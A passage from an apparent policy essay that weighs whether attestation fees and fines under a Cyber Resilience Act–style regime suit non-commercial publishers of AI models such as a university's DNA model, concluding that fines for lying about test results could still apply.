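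Neag thinks the link with money is a mistake. He argues that fees would amount to a "compliance tax", that stewards would favour the members who pay, and that well-funded projects would look safer than others whatever the quality of their code. He also says that a US government form on which software suppliers attest to secure development added paperwork without measurably improving security.

Some of his other objections don't apply well to AI. His point that stewards can't vouch for code they don't control doesn't apply to a university's own model. He also says attestations soon go out of date because software changes often. A given set of weights never changes, so a test result for it should last longer, although someone may later find a better way to bring out a hidden ability.

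A university that sold attestations for its own model would have the same conflict of interest, because it would earn more by reporting good results. The fees would also fund testing of models that companies want to use, but not of a DNA model with no commercial users, which might need testing more. Charging for attestations might count as monetising the model, and the university would then lose its lighter status. If companies are to contribute, they should pay into a common fund that chooses the testers and publishes a summary of every result. The public would have to pay for testing models with no commercial users.

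### Is a duty without a penalty only advice?

A sceptic could say that this is a complicated substitute for a fine. If a laboratory has promised to release its model on Friday but the tests will take another month, a law with no penalty may not delay the release. Companies that can be fined at least have to consider what a breach could cost them.

The usual reply is that fining a small nonprofit would stop it publishing without making anyone safer. The CRA's highest fine for manufacturers, €15 million, is more than forty times the estimated $340,000 cost of training a 7-billion-parameter DNA model. As Lawson notes, authorities have to consider an organisation's size when they set a fine, so an actual fine would be far smaller. Still, the risk of a fine might lead a university's lawyers to advise against publishing. Any fine would also come out of the same budget as the tests, and the weights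 would remain public whether or not the organisation was fined.

That reply is convincing for a well-meaning but understaffed institute. A legal duty also has some force without a fine. A funder can write the duty into a contract, and a researcher who wants two more weeks for testing can cite the law when the head of the laboratory objects.

The reply is much less convincing for a rich university, which could pay a modest fine without closing anything, and it fails for deliberate concealment. Suppose a team finds that its model gives substantial help with making a dangerous virus, then publishes the weights and tells the authority that the tests found nothing. A lack of money didn't cause that lie. The CRA exempts stewards even from its fine for misleading the authorities. An AI law could spare non-commercial publishers from fines for late or incomplete work but still fine them for lying,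 in proportion to their size, since even the poorest institute can report its test results truthfully.
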